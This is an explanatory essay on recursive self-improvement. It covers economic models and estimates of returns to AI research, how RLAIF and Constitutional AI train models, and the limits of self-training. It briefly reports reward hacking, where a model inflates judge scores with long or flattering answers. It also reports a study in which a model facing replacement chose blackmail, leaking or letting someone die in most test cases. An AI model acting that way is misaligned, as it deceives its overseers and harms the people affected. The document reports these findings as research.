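In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers argued the opposite by induction from slightly better systems to superintelligence, meaning systems as far beyond the most intelligent people as those people are beyond a mouse. His argument uses a premise he called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

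If every system can design one that is 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability grows almost elevenfold in 25 generations. If the thesis fails, capability can level off, as it did in the loop whose gains halved each round. Chalmers considered diminishing returns but thought increasing returns more likely. He noted that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important.

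Thorstad thinks Turing's example is too little evidence for a claim about many generations of growth. Turing also worked when the field was new, so his example shows that talent can matter a great deal at the start, but not that the fiftieth improvement will come as easily as the first.

### A model with two exponents

Yudkowsky's name for the disputed quantity, in a 2013 passage that *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reproduces, was "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Economists can express it with a standard model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of capability, and let *E* be research effort. The proportional growth rate of *A* is then

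growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much research speeds up with extra effort. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as software improves.

Feedback begins when AI systems do the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

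Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on the ratio λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With β = 1, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last when *r* is 0.7, and about 0.71 times as long when *r* is 1.5. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

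| Case (β = 1) | Fifth doubling takes | First five take | First ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort stays fixed | 16 years | 31 years | 1,023 years |
| *r* = 0.7 | 2.3 years | 7.9 years | 30 years |
| *r* = 1 | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| *r* = 1.5 | 3 months | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

At *r* = 0.7, progress slows but never stops. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, and they take 30 years with feedback instead of 1,023 without it. Each gain makes the next one easier than it would otherwise have been, so this counts as recursive self-improvement even though each doubling takes longer than the last. The blog post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* says the feedback "could easily peter out". In this model, a low *r* would not be enough to stop progress completely. That would require something more, such as a ceiling on efficiency or an exponent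 that keeps getting worse.

At *r* = 1.5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. That can't happen, so at least one assumption must fail before then. The model assumes that:

- AI systems do all the research, with no step that has to wait for people.
- The stock of chips stays fixed, and a shortage of chips for experiments never holds back research.
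- λ and β stay constant, and software efficiency has no ceiling.
- Each improvement goes to work immediately.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concentrates on the last of these. It concludes from a mathematical analysis that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the *r* = 1.5 example, the ninth doubling would have to take about three weeks. If training and testing a new model takes longer than that, growth will be slower than the formula predicts. It could still be faster than exponential without approaching infinity in a finite time.

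### Estimates of *r*

Bloom and colleagues' finding about chips shows that rising difficulty alone doesn't settle whether self-improvement would die out. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings of effort, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, an *r* of about 5, even though ideas became much harder to find. This doesn't mean that chips could have improved themselves, because denser chips did not automatically supply more chip designers. But a sceptic needs to show that β is larger than λ, not just above zero.

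The same caution applies to a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But ideas can get harder to find without *r* being below 1.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a hypothetical system that can do all of AI research and development. It uses the record of past software progress to compare the strength of the feedback with diminishing returns. The result is a number, *r*, and values above 1 favour acceleration. The research group Epoch AI had estimated an *r* of about 1.4 for computer vision, which has one of the better records, and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In a follow-up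 the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. The central value favours acceleration, but much of the range lies below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and lower estimate. It divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which gives *r* if both have been growing steadily. The paper takes efficiency to have tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories and the world's supply of AI chips also grew about threefold a year, so the paper sets *r* at 1, exactly on the boundary.

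Other estimates of software progress would make *r* lower or higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite some research that estimates progress at 2.5 times a year for the largest models, which would make *r* about 0.8. An estimate for the whole process of developing a model, including the training after pretraining, is 10 times a year, which would make *r* about 2.1.

The uncertainty is hard to remove because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from improvements that growth in computing power doesn't explain, so better training data can look like better software. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found that past progress helped large training runs much more than small ones, so some of the gain might disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues read that finding differently. They suggest researchers may have looked for methods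 that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips. Researchers might look for different methods if the supply were fixed.

### Can research labour replace chips?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips for experiments, most of the researchers might have to wait for chips.

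The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research labour and chips start with equal weight in a standard formula for research effort, and labour then rises a hundredfold while chips stay fixed. If σ is 0.5, research effort about doubles, and no further increase in labour could push it beyond twice the starting level. If σ is 1, effort rises tenfold, and if σ is 2, about thirtyfold.

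Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how these labs changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. If labs readily switch to whichever input has become cheaper, each can probably replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers. In the first, which compared labour with total research computing, σ was about 2.6, so labour could largely replace chips. The second accounted for the growing size of the largest training runs, assuming that useful experiments must grow with them. In that version, σ was close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Which version is right depends on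 whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model, and we can't determine that from past spending.

Even a low σ might not end self-improvement, because more efficient software can reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But if useful experiments must stay near the size of the largest models, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number at once.

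Human labour can be a bottleneck too. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if the automation is complete. If people still have to do sufficiently important parts of the work, growth stays steady. For example, if a project has ten stages that take a week each and AI finishes nine of them instantly, the project still takes a week. That is ten times faster than before, but making the AI better at those nine stages won't speed it up any further.

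Adding AI researchers may also help less than the model assumes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones, and that these gains may run out. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more repetition and wasted effort as laboratories add agents and computing power. Both arguments imply that λ is small when effort grows only through extra copies.

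One experiment supports the view that returns diminish quickly. The evaluation group METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once spending on a run reached a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run on one small model, so it can't show how better agents would do, and recursive self-improvement would produce better agents as well as more of them.

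### The 2026 estimates

The simple model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and estimate the connection instead. They ask when progress would accelerate with no growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*r* × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from more efficient software) > 1

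Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch's data suggest that tripling the computing power used in training adds about 7 points, and the researchers assume that tripling software efficiency does the same. In the units of their formula, the last term is about 6.5. With *r* at 1, the condition holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

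They have almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they make a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. With that estimate, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger for self-improvement not to die out.

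Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the effect of each point is growing, so an average over the period may understate the current effect. Replacing one input at a time with other figures they cite gives very different results.

| Inputs | Strength of the loop (above 1, progress accelerates) |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency triples each year; AI makes staff 4 times as productive | 0.56 |
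| Efficiency rises tenfold each year instead | 1.2 |
| Staff become 2 times as productive instead | 0.28 |
| Staff become 1.4 times as productive instead | 0.14 |
| Staff become 4 times as productive, but labour is only a third of research costs | 0.19 |

The productivity gains of 1.4 and 2 come from METR's survey of technical workers. The last row uses labour's share of costs as its share of research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues' method implies if laboratories spend efficiently.

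The tenfold figure would put the loop above the threshold, but that calculation combines a recent estimate of software progress with older figures for research effort. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has also grown much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than in the second row.

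The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more pessimistic about acceleration. He estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the table's scale. He credits the economists' model in his chart, and the table's last two rows show that plausible inputs to that model can produce a result like his. The gap between a factor of 1.8 and a factor of 5 to 10 could therefore come from different inputs alone, without any disagreement about how self-improvement works. Someone who discounts engineers' reports of their own productivity, or who counts chips as most of the research effort, will get a figure close to Naam's.

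Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that overall AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. He expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong. That lack of acceleration is weaker evidence than it might seem. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same contest between feedback and rising difficulty, and finds that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, for example because companies are buying more chips. Both 2026 estimates came before METR's November study of Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, that study found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

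The weakest input is the effect of better AI on research effort. It rests on people's estimates of their own productivity, mostly in coding, which is only part of research. In a July note, METR (2026) published comments by two of the economics paper's authors, who call this relationship the most uncertain and the calibration "very loose". They could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The share of research spending used to run AI researchers is almost unknown outside the laboratories, and *r* could be half or twice the value they chose.

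Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories publish their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers. A more direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they suggest first asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

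### Short bursts and other sources of growth

A loop above the threshold today might not stay there. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 to $55, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it to $50.50. The total always stays above $50, so efficiency can never quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect bursts of improvement that level off in this way, because AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check.

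AI systems' ability to do AI research might also improve faster than their other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the economy. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* uses the same distinction to argue that large gains in mathematics and coding may carry over poorly to most other jobs. If so, AI systems could rapidly get better at designing AI without approaching Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at everything.

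The threshold calculation leaves out money. More capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data that make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. The economic loop is slower because it requires building chip factories, data centres and power stations. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

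## How does RLAIF work, and what does one round achieve?

A round of RLAIF trains a model to give answers that an AI judge prefers. It can work even when the judge is the same model, so a language model can improve itself at least once. But many reported gains came from judges stronger than the model in training, and most of the improvement has been in models' behavior. The trained model would also have to be better at AI research to strengthen the feedback loop that economists have tried to measure, and RLAIF doesn't usually train that skill.

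### One prompt, step by step

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced RLAIF, uses the example of a user who asks a chatbot for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In the usual version of the method, the request goes through four steps. The probabilities here are invented.

1. The starting model writes two answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Answer A recommends an app for breaking into networks. Answer B refuses and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy.
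2. A judge model reads the request, both answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The developers read off the probability that the judge gives to each choice, say 80 per cent for B and 20 per cent for A.
3. The developers repeat this for many thousands of prompts and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model gives any answer a single number, which is higher for the kinds of answer that the judge prefers.
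4. The model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works the same way, except that people make the choices in step 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with an AI's estimate of that probability.

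Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, then

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. B has to score about 1.39 points higher than A to match the judge's 80 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its probabilities are as close as possible to the judge's across all the comparisons. The reward model can then score answers that the judge has not compared.

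Step 4 has two aims, to raise the score and to stay close to the starting model. Training looks for the model that maximises

E[*s*(*y*) − *w* × ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))]

Here *y* is an answer from the model in training, *p*(*y*) is the probability that this model writes it, and *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model would. E is the average over prompts and answers. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more, and *w* sets the size of the penalty for this difference.

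If A and B were the only possible answers, the best model under this formula would multiply the starting odds of B by *e*^(1.39/*w*). If the starting model gives answer B 10 per cent of the time, the best model would give it 31 per cent of the time with *w* at 1, 64 per cent with *w* at 0.5, and 97 per cent with *w* at 0.25.

An answer too rare to appear during training never gets a score, so RLAIF mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already give. But the same weights produce all the model's answers, so the change can carry over to requests that were not in the training set.

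The penalty is there because scores are imperfect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. If the judge scores long or flattering answers too highly, the model can raise its score by writing them, without getting better at the task. This is called reward hacking, and it is more likely when the model's answers become less like those used to fit the reward model.

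*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, introduced a variant that skips the reward model. Instead, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. If it gives a 50 per cent probability to a rating of 8, 30 per cent to 7 and 20 per cent to 9, the answer's score is the weighted average, 7.9, which the researchers rescale to between −1 and 1. A reward model fitted to the starting model's answers goes out of date as training changes the model's answers. Direct scoring avoids this problem, but the judge has to run on every answer throughout training.

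### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful. Before the steps above, they added a stage in which this model criticised and rewrote its own answers.

When the model was asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended a made-up hacking app. The researchers told it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against the hacking. They ran this critique and rewrite four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. Finally, they trained a pretrained model on the revised answers so that it would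 give answers like them at the first attempt.

This stage helps with the problem of rare answers. A model that almost always assists with hacking seldom writes a refusal for the judge to prefer, but after learning from the revisions it refuses often. The critiques mattered less than the revisions. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did almost as well when told to rewrite an answer without criticising it first.

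In the second stage, a judge chose between two answers to each prompt, and the researchers then carried out the remaining steps of RLAIF. Crowdworkers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. It was also almost never evasive. The comparison probably favoured the new model, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

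People still supplied the principles, 42,496 of the prompts and 135,296 comparisons of how helpful answers were, although the paper describes the method as self-improvement. AI feedback replaced only the human labels for harm. The researchers also found that when they trained the model too much, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

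### Learning from a stronger judge

Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback. They trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. The AI feedback came from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model from the same family.

Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71 per cent of the time, and preferred those of a model trained on human feedback 73 per cent of the time. In helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Neither difference between the two training methods was statistically significant. In the third task, raters judged 88 per cent of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the model trained on human feedback and 64 per cent for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

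AI preferences can therefore replace human preferences on tasks like these. However, the small model may only have been catching up with the large one. Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to a judge's labels can be seen as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is easy to mistake this transfer for a benefit of RLAIF itself. In a common recipe at the time, a model first learned to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then went through RLAIF with the stronger GPT-4 as judge. The RLAIF stage seemed to add a great deal.

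Sharma and colleagues tested RLAIF on several openly available models, using about 46,000 prompts from people's conversations with ChatGPT. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the judge's choices without a separate reward model. RLAIF raised the models' scores on an instruction-following test, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But every model did as well or better when it was trained to imitate GPT-4's answers instead. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the judgements, RLAIF added little or nothing.

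Most of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning therefore came from using GPT-4 in the second stage. GPT-4 was far stronger than any of the models being trained, so the result doesn't show that self-judgement fails. The result also covers only single requests and models from 2023 and early 2024. Still, a laboratory training the most capable model has no better model to imitate, so it can't get the same benefit that way.

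Sharma and colleagues also simulated the problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. Training on the judge's feedback improved the student, but it still did worse than a student that copied the teacher, because it had written too few good answers for the judge to choose from.

A model's starting abilities matter too. In another test by Sharma and colleagues, changing the model made far more difference than changing the answers it learned from. They trained two models of similar size, each once on preferences between its own answers and once on preferences between the other model's. Mistral 7B scored 71.1 per cent with its own answers and 68.5 per cent with Llama 7B's, while Llama 7B scored less than 48 per cent either way.

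### Learning from an equal judge

Lee and colleagues also ran three tests with a judge no larger than the model being trained. These tests are more relevant to self-improvement than their main experiment.

| Judge | Task | How often raters preferred the trained model to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger model, through a reward model | Summaries | 71% |
| Same-size model, through a reward model | Summaries | 68% |
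| Same-size model, scoring directly | Summaries | 74% |
| The starting model itself, scoring directly | Helpful dialogue | 66% |

Some of the gain in the summaries came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries and raters tend to like those. After a statistical adjustment for length, the figures fell to 59 per cent for both the large judge and the same-size judge, and to 65 per cent for direct scoring.

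Training with the same-size judge worked surprisingly well, even though the judge agreed with human choices between summaries only 62.7 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. It also chose the same position 56 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped the two summaries, a bias they reduced by averaging the results from both orders. The large judge agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, but after the adjustment for length, the model trained with it did no better than the one trained with the same-size judge. A model can apparently learn from a judge that is right only slightly more often than chance, perhaps because choosing a better answer is easier than writing one.

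In the summary tests, the judge was a general-purpose version of PaLM 2 XS, while the model in training had already learned to summarise Reddit posts. Each might have contained information that the other lacked, so these tests were not strict self-improvement. In the dialogue test, the two started as exactly the same model. Lee and colleagues describe that result as strict self-improvement, which is fair for a single improvement.

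People still wrote the judge's instructions on what to reward, and the prompts came from an existing collection of conversations between people and an AI assistant. For each training run, the researchers picked the final model from four candidates, using another model's comparisons and their own reading of about a dozen examples. They measured whether people liked the answers better, which doesn't show whether the trained model had become a better judge or could train a successor more effectively.

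### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use AI feedback for much more than choosing between two chat answers. One common approach gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out, the reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = criteria met / total criteria

A rubric for the wifi request might require the answer to refuse, explain why, suggest asking the neighbour for the password, and avoid a lecture. An answer that does the first three and then lectures the user would score 0.75. Some rubrics give criteria different weights. The rubric-writing prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, with a fourth category for common mistakes.

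Rubrics are useful for tasks with no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice. They can also help where a correct answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when it reaches the right answer.

Many judges now also reason before they score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) distinguishes reward models that output a number directly from generative ones, which write a critique that includes the score. A generative judge may write a different critique each time, so developers can run it several times and combine the scores. This lets them use more computing power for judging without training a larger judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a judge that writes its own rubric before choosing between two answers.

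These judges often learn to judge with outside help. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), Reward Reasoning Models, which weigh several criteria before choosing, are rewarded during training for agreeing with human evaluations. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, the judge learns from a version of itself that is given criteria provided by experts. A model may therefore appear to judge itself even though people supplied much of the basis for its judgments.

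The choice of judge still makes a large difference. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. Simply averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. A larger judge isn't always better. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to raise a model's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised it only to 0.594.

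Even a single training run can go on too long. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell over the last two passes.

Anthropic still uses AI feedback to train its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for future versions of Claude, including rankings of responses. So Claude already helps train its successors, though this doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

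*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple and Johns Hopkins University, went further by having one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write the training tasks and rubrics, check them, judge the answers and learn from the results. People provided general instructions, a short list of subjects and risks, and a statement of how the model should behave, adapted mostly from Claude's constitution and another published document. The model used these to write 14,274 training prompts.

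### What one round leaves fixed

A round of RLAIF changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It normally leaves these things as they were:

- The principles: people write the constitution or the judge's instructions, and the judge applies them without revising them.
- The prompts: developers choose them before training. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues' model wrote its own, but people chose the subjects.
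- The algorithm: the model doesn't change how the system samples answers, how it turns judgements into rewards, or the size of the penalty for drifting.
- The architecture: the trained model has the same layers and connections as before.
- The computing budget: a better score doesn't give the model more chips or a longer training run.

Most of these experiments also keep the judge model frozen. The developers could choose to make the trained model the judge for another round.

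AI researchers can make training more efficient by changing a model's architecture or training algorithm. If a laboratory asks a model to design a better one, that could be recursive self-improvement, but it isn't RLAIF. The improvement would come from the model's ability to do research, which RLAIF may or may not have increased.

### Better behaviour and better research

RLAIF can change a model's behaviour a great deal without making it noticeably more capable. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues tested their model as an email agent that was about to be replaced and could respond by blackmailing someone, leaking information or letting someone die. Before training, it took unethical actions in 79.1 per cent of cases. This fell to 9.0 per cent after reinforcement learning on its own judgements, and to 3.8 per cent when it instead learned to imitate the best of its own answers.

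General ability hardly moved, as the two tests below show.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating its best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical actions as an email agent | 79.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 85.2% | 84.2% | 82.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 86.8% | 87.0% | 84.7% |

The researchers were trying to make the model safer while preserving its abilities, so this isn't a failure. The reward measured how well answers followed the rubrics and the statement of good behaviour. Rewarding a model for refusing to blackmail people doesn't teach it the skills needed to design a better model, which include choosing promising experiments, writing code that trains models correctly and working out why a result is misleading.

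Better behaviour can still help with research indirectly. Training a pretrained model to follow instructions makes it much easier for engineers to use what the model already knows about machine learning. But once the model follows instructions reliably, more of this training adds little.

Developers can also reward research skills directly. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, a skill that AI research needs. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so it was no stronger than the model being trained. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70 per cent of research goals.

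However, the judge had information that the model in training lacked. Other AI models had turned each of a set of published papers into a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements. The model received only the goal, while the judge also received the rubric, so it could check a plan against lessons from existing research. Goel and colleagues' method therefore uses self-grading to learn from human research, and it would need other rubrics for problems that nobody has solved. The researchers also didn't carry out the plans, so the experts' preference is only indirect evidence that the model would do better research.

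## How can a model learn from its own judgement?

A model can often recognise a good answer that it rarely gives, and training on its own judgements can make it give that answer more often. It can't learn facts such as who won a village chess tournament this way if its training data never mentioned them. How much the model improves depends on how well it judges answers, and on whether its mistakes as a judge are random or systematic.

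### Imitation alone

In the simplest kind of self-training, a successor learns to imitate its predecessor's outputs, with no judge involved. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this leads nowhere. Training of this kind usually minimises the successor's cross-entropy, which is low when the successor gives a high probability to the examples it learns from. If *Q* is the predecessor's distribution of outputs and *R* is the successor's, then

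cross-entropy = H(*Q*) + D(*Q* ‖ *R*)

H(*Q*) is the predecessor's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, and the successor can't change it. D(*Q* ‖ *R*) is the KL divergence used in the RLAIF penalty. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of its predecessor.

Suppose a successor is trained to imitate its predecessor, which answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60 per cent. An exact copy of the predecessor has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, where lower is better. A successor that is right 90 per cent of the time has a cross-entropy of 2.05 bits. Because most of the training examples contain the wrong answer, the training penalises the more accurate model.

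Real training is inexact, so a successor will differ somewhat from its predecessor. But the objective does nothing to make that difference useful, and repeated copying errors can lead to model collapse. Zenil and colleagues conclude that any improvement must come from something besides imitation. Although they say in their subtitle that self-improvement is "not near" without a different kind of system, they describe their central thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

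RLAIF goes beyond imitation because the judge's scores change which answers the model learns to give, so the result about imitation doesn't rule it out. But that result does mean that when a model judges itself, all the improvement depends on the quality of its judgements.

### Information and access to it

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule out even that. Let *M* be some unknown fact about the world, *D* the data a learner has, and *Y* anything the learner produces from that data. The theorem states that

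I(*M*; *Y*) ≤ I(*M*; *D*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the data can lose information about *M* but never add any. Picking words at random doesn't add any either, because the random choices have nothing to do with *M*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that successful self-training seems at first to violate this theorem.

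It isn't one, because having information is different from being able to use it. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of *n* digits that are all 0 except for a single 1. The list determines the position of the 1 completely, but someone who has looked at only *b* of the digits may not have found it yet. On average, that person has gained

log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) × log₂(*n* − *b*)

bits of information about the position. For a list of 1,024 digits, this is 0 bits at the start, 5.5 bits halfway through and the full 10 bits once only one digit remains unread. The list has not changed. More work has simply made more of its information usable.

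Arithmetic has many cases like this. The factors of 8,633 follow from the number itself, but a model that answers immediately may well get them wrong. With more time, it can multiply several pairs and confirm that 89 × 97 is right. It could then learn to give that answer on the first attempt, without anyone telling it anything new. Much of mathematics and programming consists of working out the consequences of things already known, so the inequality leaves a lot of room for improvement there, though none in the chess tournament example.

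The theorem also applies only if *D* includes everything that goes into the process, which in RLAIF means counting the prompts and principles that people write. A principle, for example, specifies the behaviour the developers want, which the model could not have worked out alone.

### The generation-verification gap

If a model's judgements are to improve its answers, they have to pick out answers that are better than its average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this directly. A model writes many answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the researchers keep the ones with high scores. The generation-verification gap is

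gap = accuracy of the selected answers − accuracy of all the answers

In self-improvement, the same model generates the answers and judges them. The definition also allows a separate judge, and it covers methods that give high-scoring answers more weight instead of discarding the rest.

Song and colleagues list three conditions for a round of self-training to work. The model's answers to a question must vary, since a judge can't pick out a better answer from 128 identical ones. The judge must tend to score better answers higher. And training must teach the model to reproduce the selected answers faithfully, because the gain in accuracy is the gap minus whatever is lost in training.

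Measuring the gap before training also avoids the common mistake of treating any rise in score as a gain in ability. In one experiment, two models' scores rose by more than the gap could explain. The models had learned to put their final answers in the format the test required, which did not make them better at mathematics.

For the main measurements, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models that had only been pretrained. The table shows results for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy of all the answers, and the second is the gap in percentage points.

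| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 26.2%, +0.2 | 76.4%, +2.4 | 81.7%, +2.5 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 0.7%, −0.1 | 2.1%, −0.1 | 8.8%, +17.0 |
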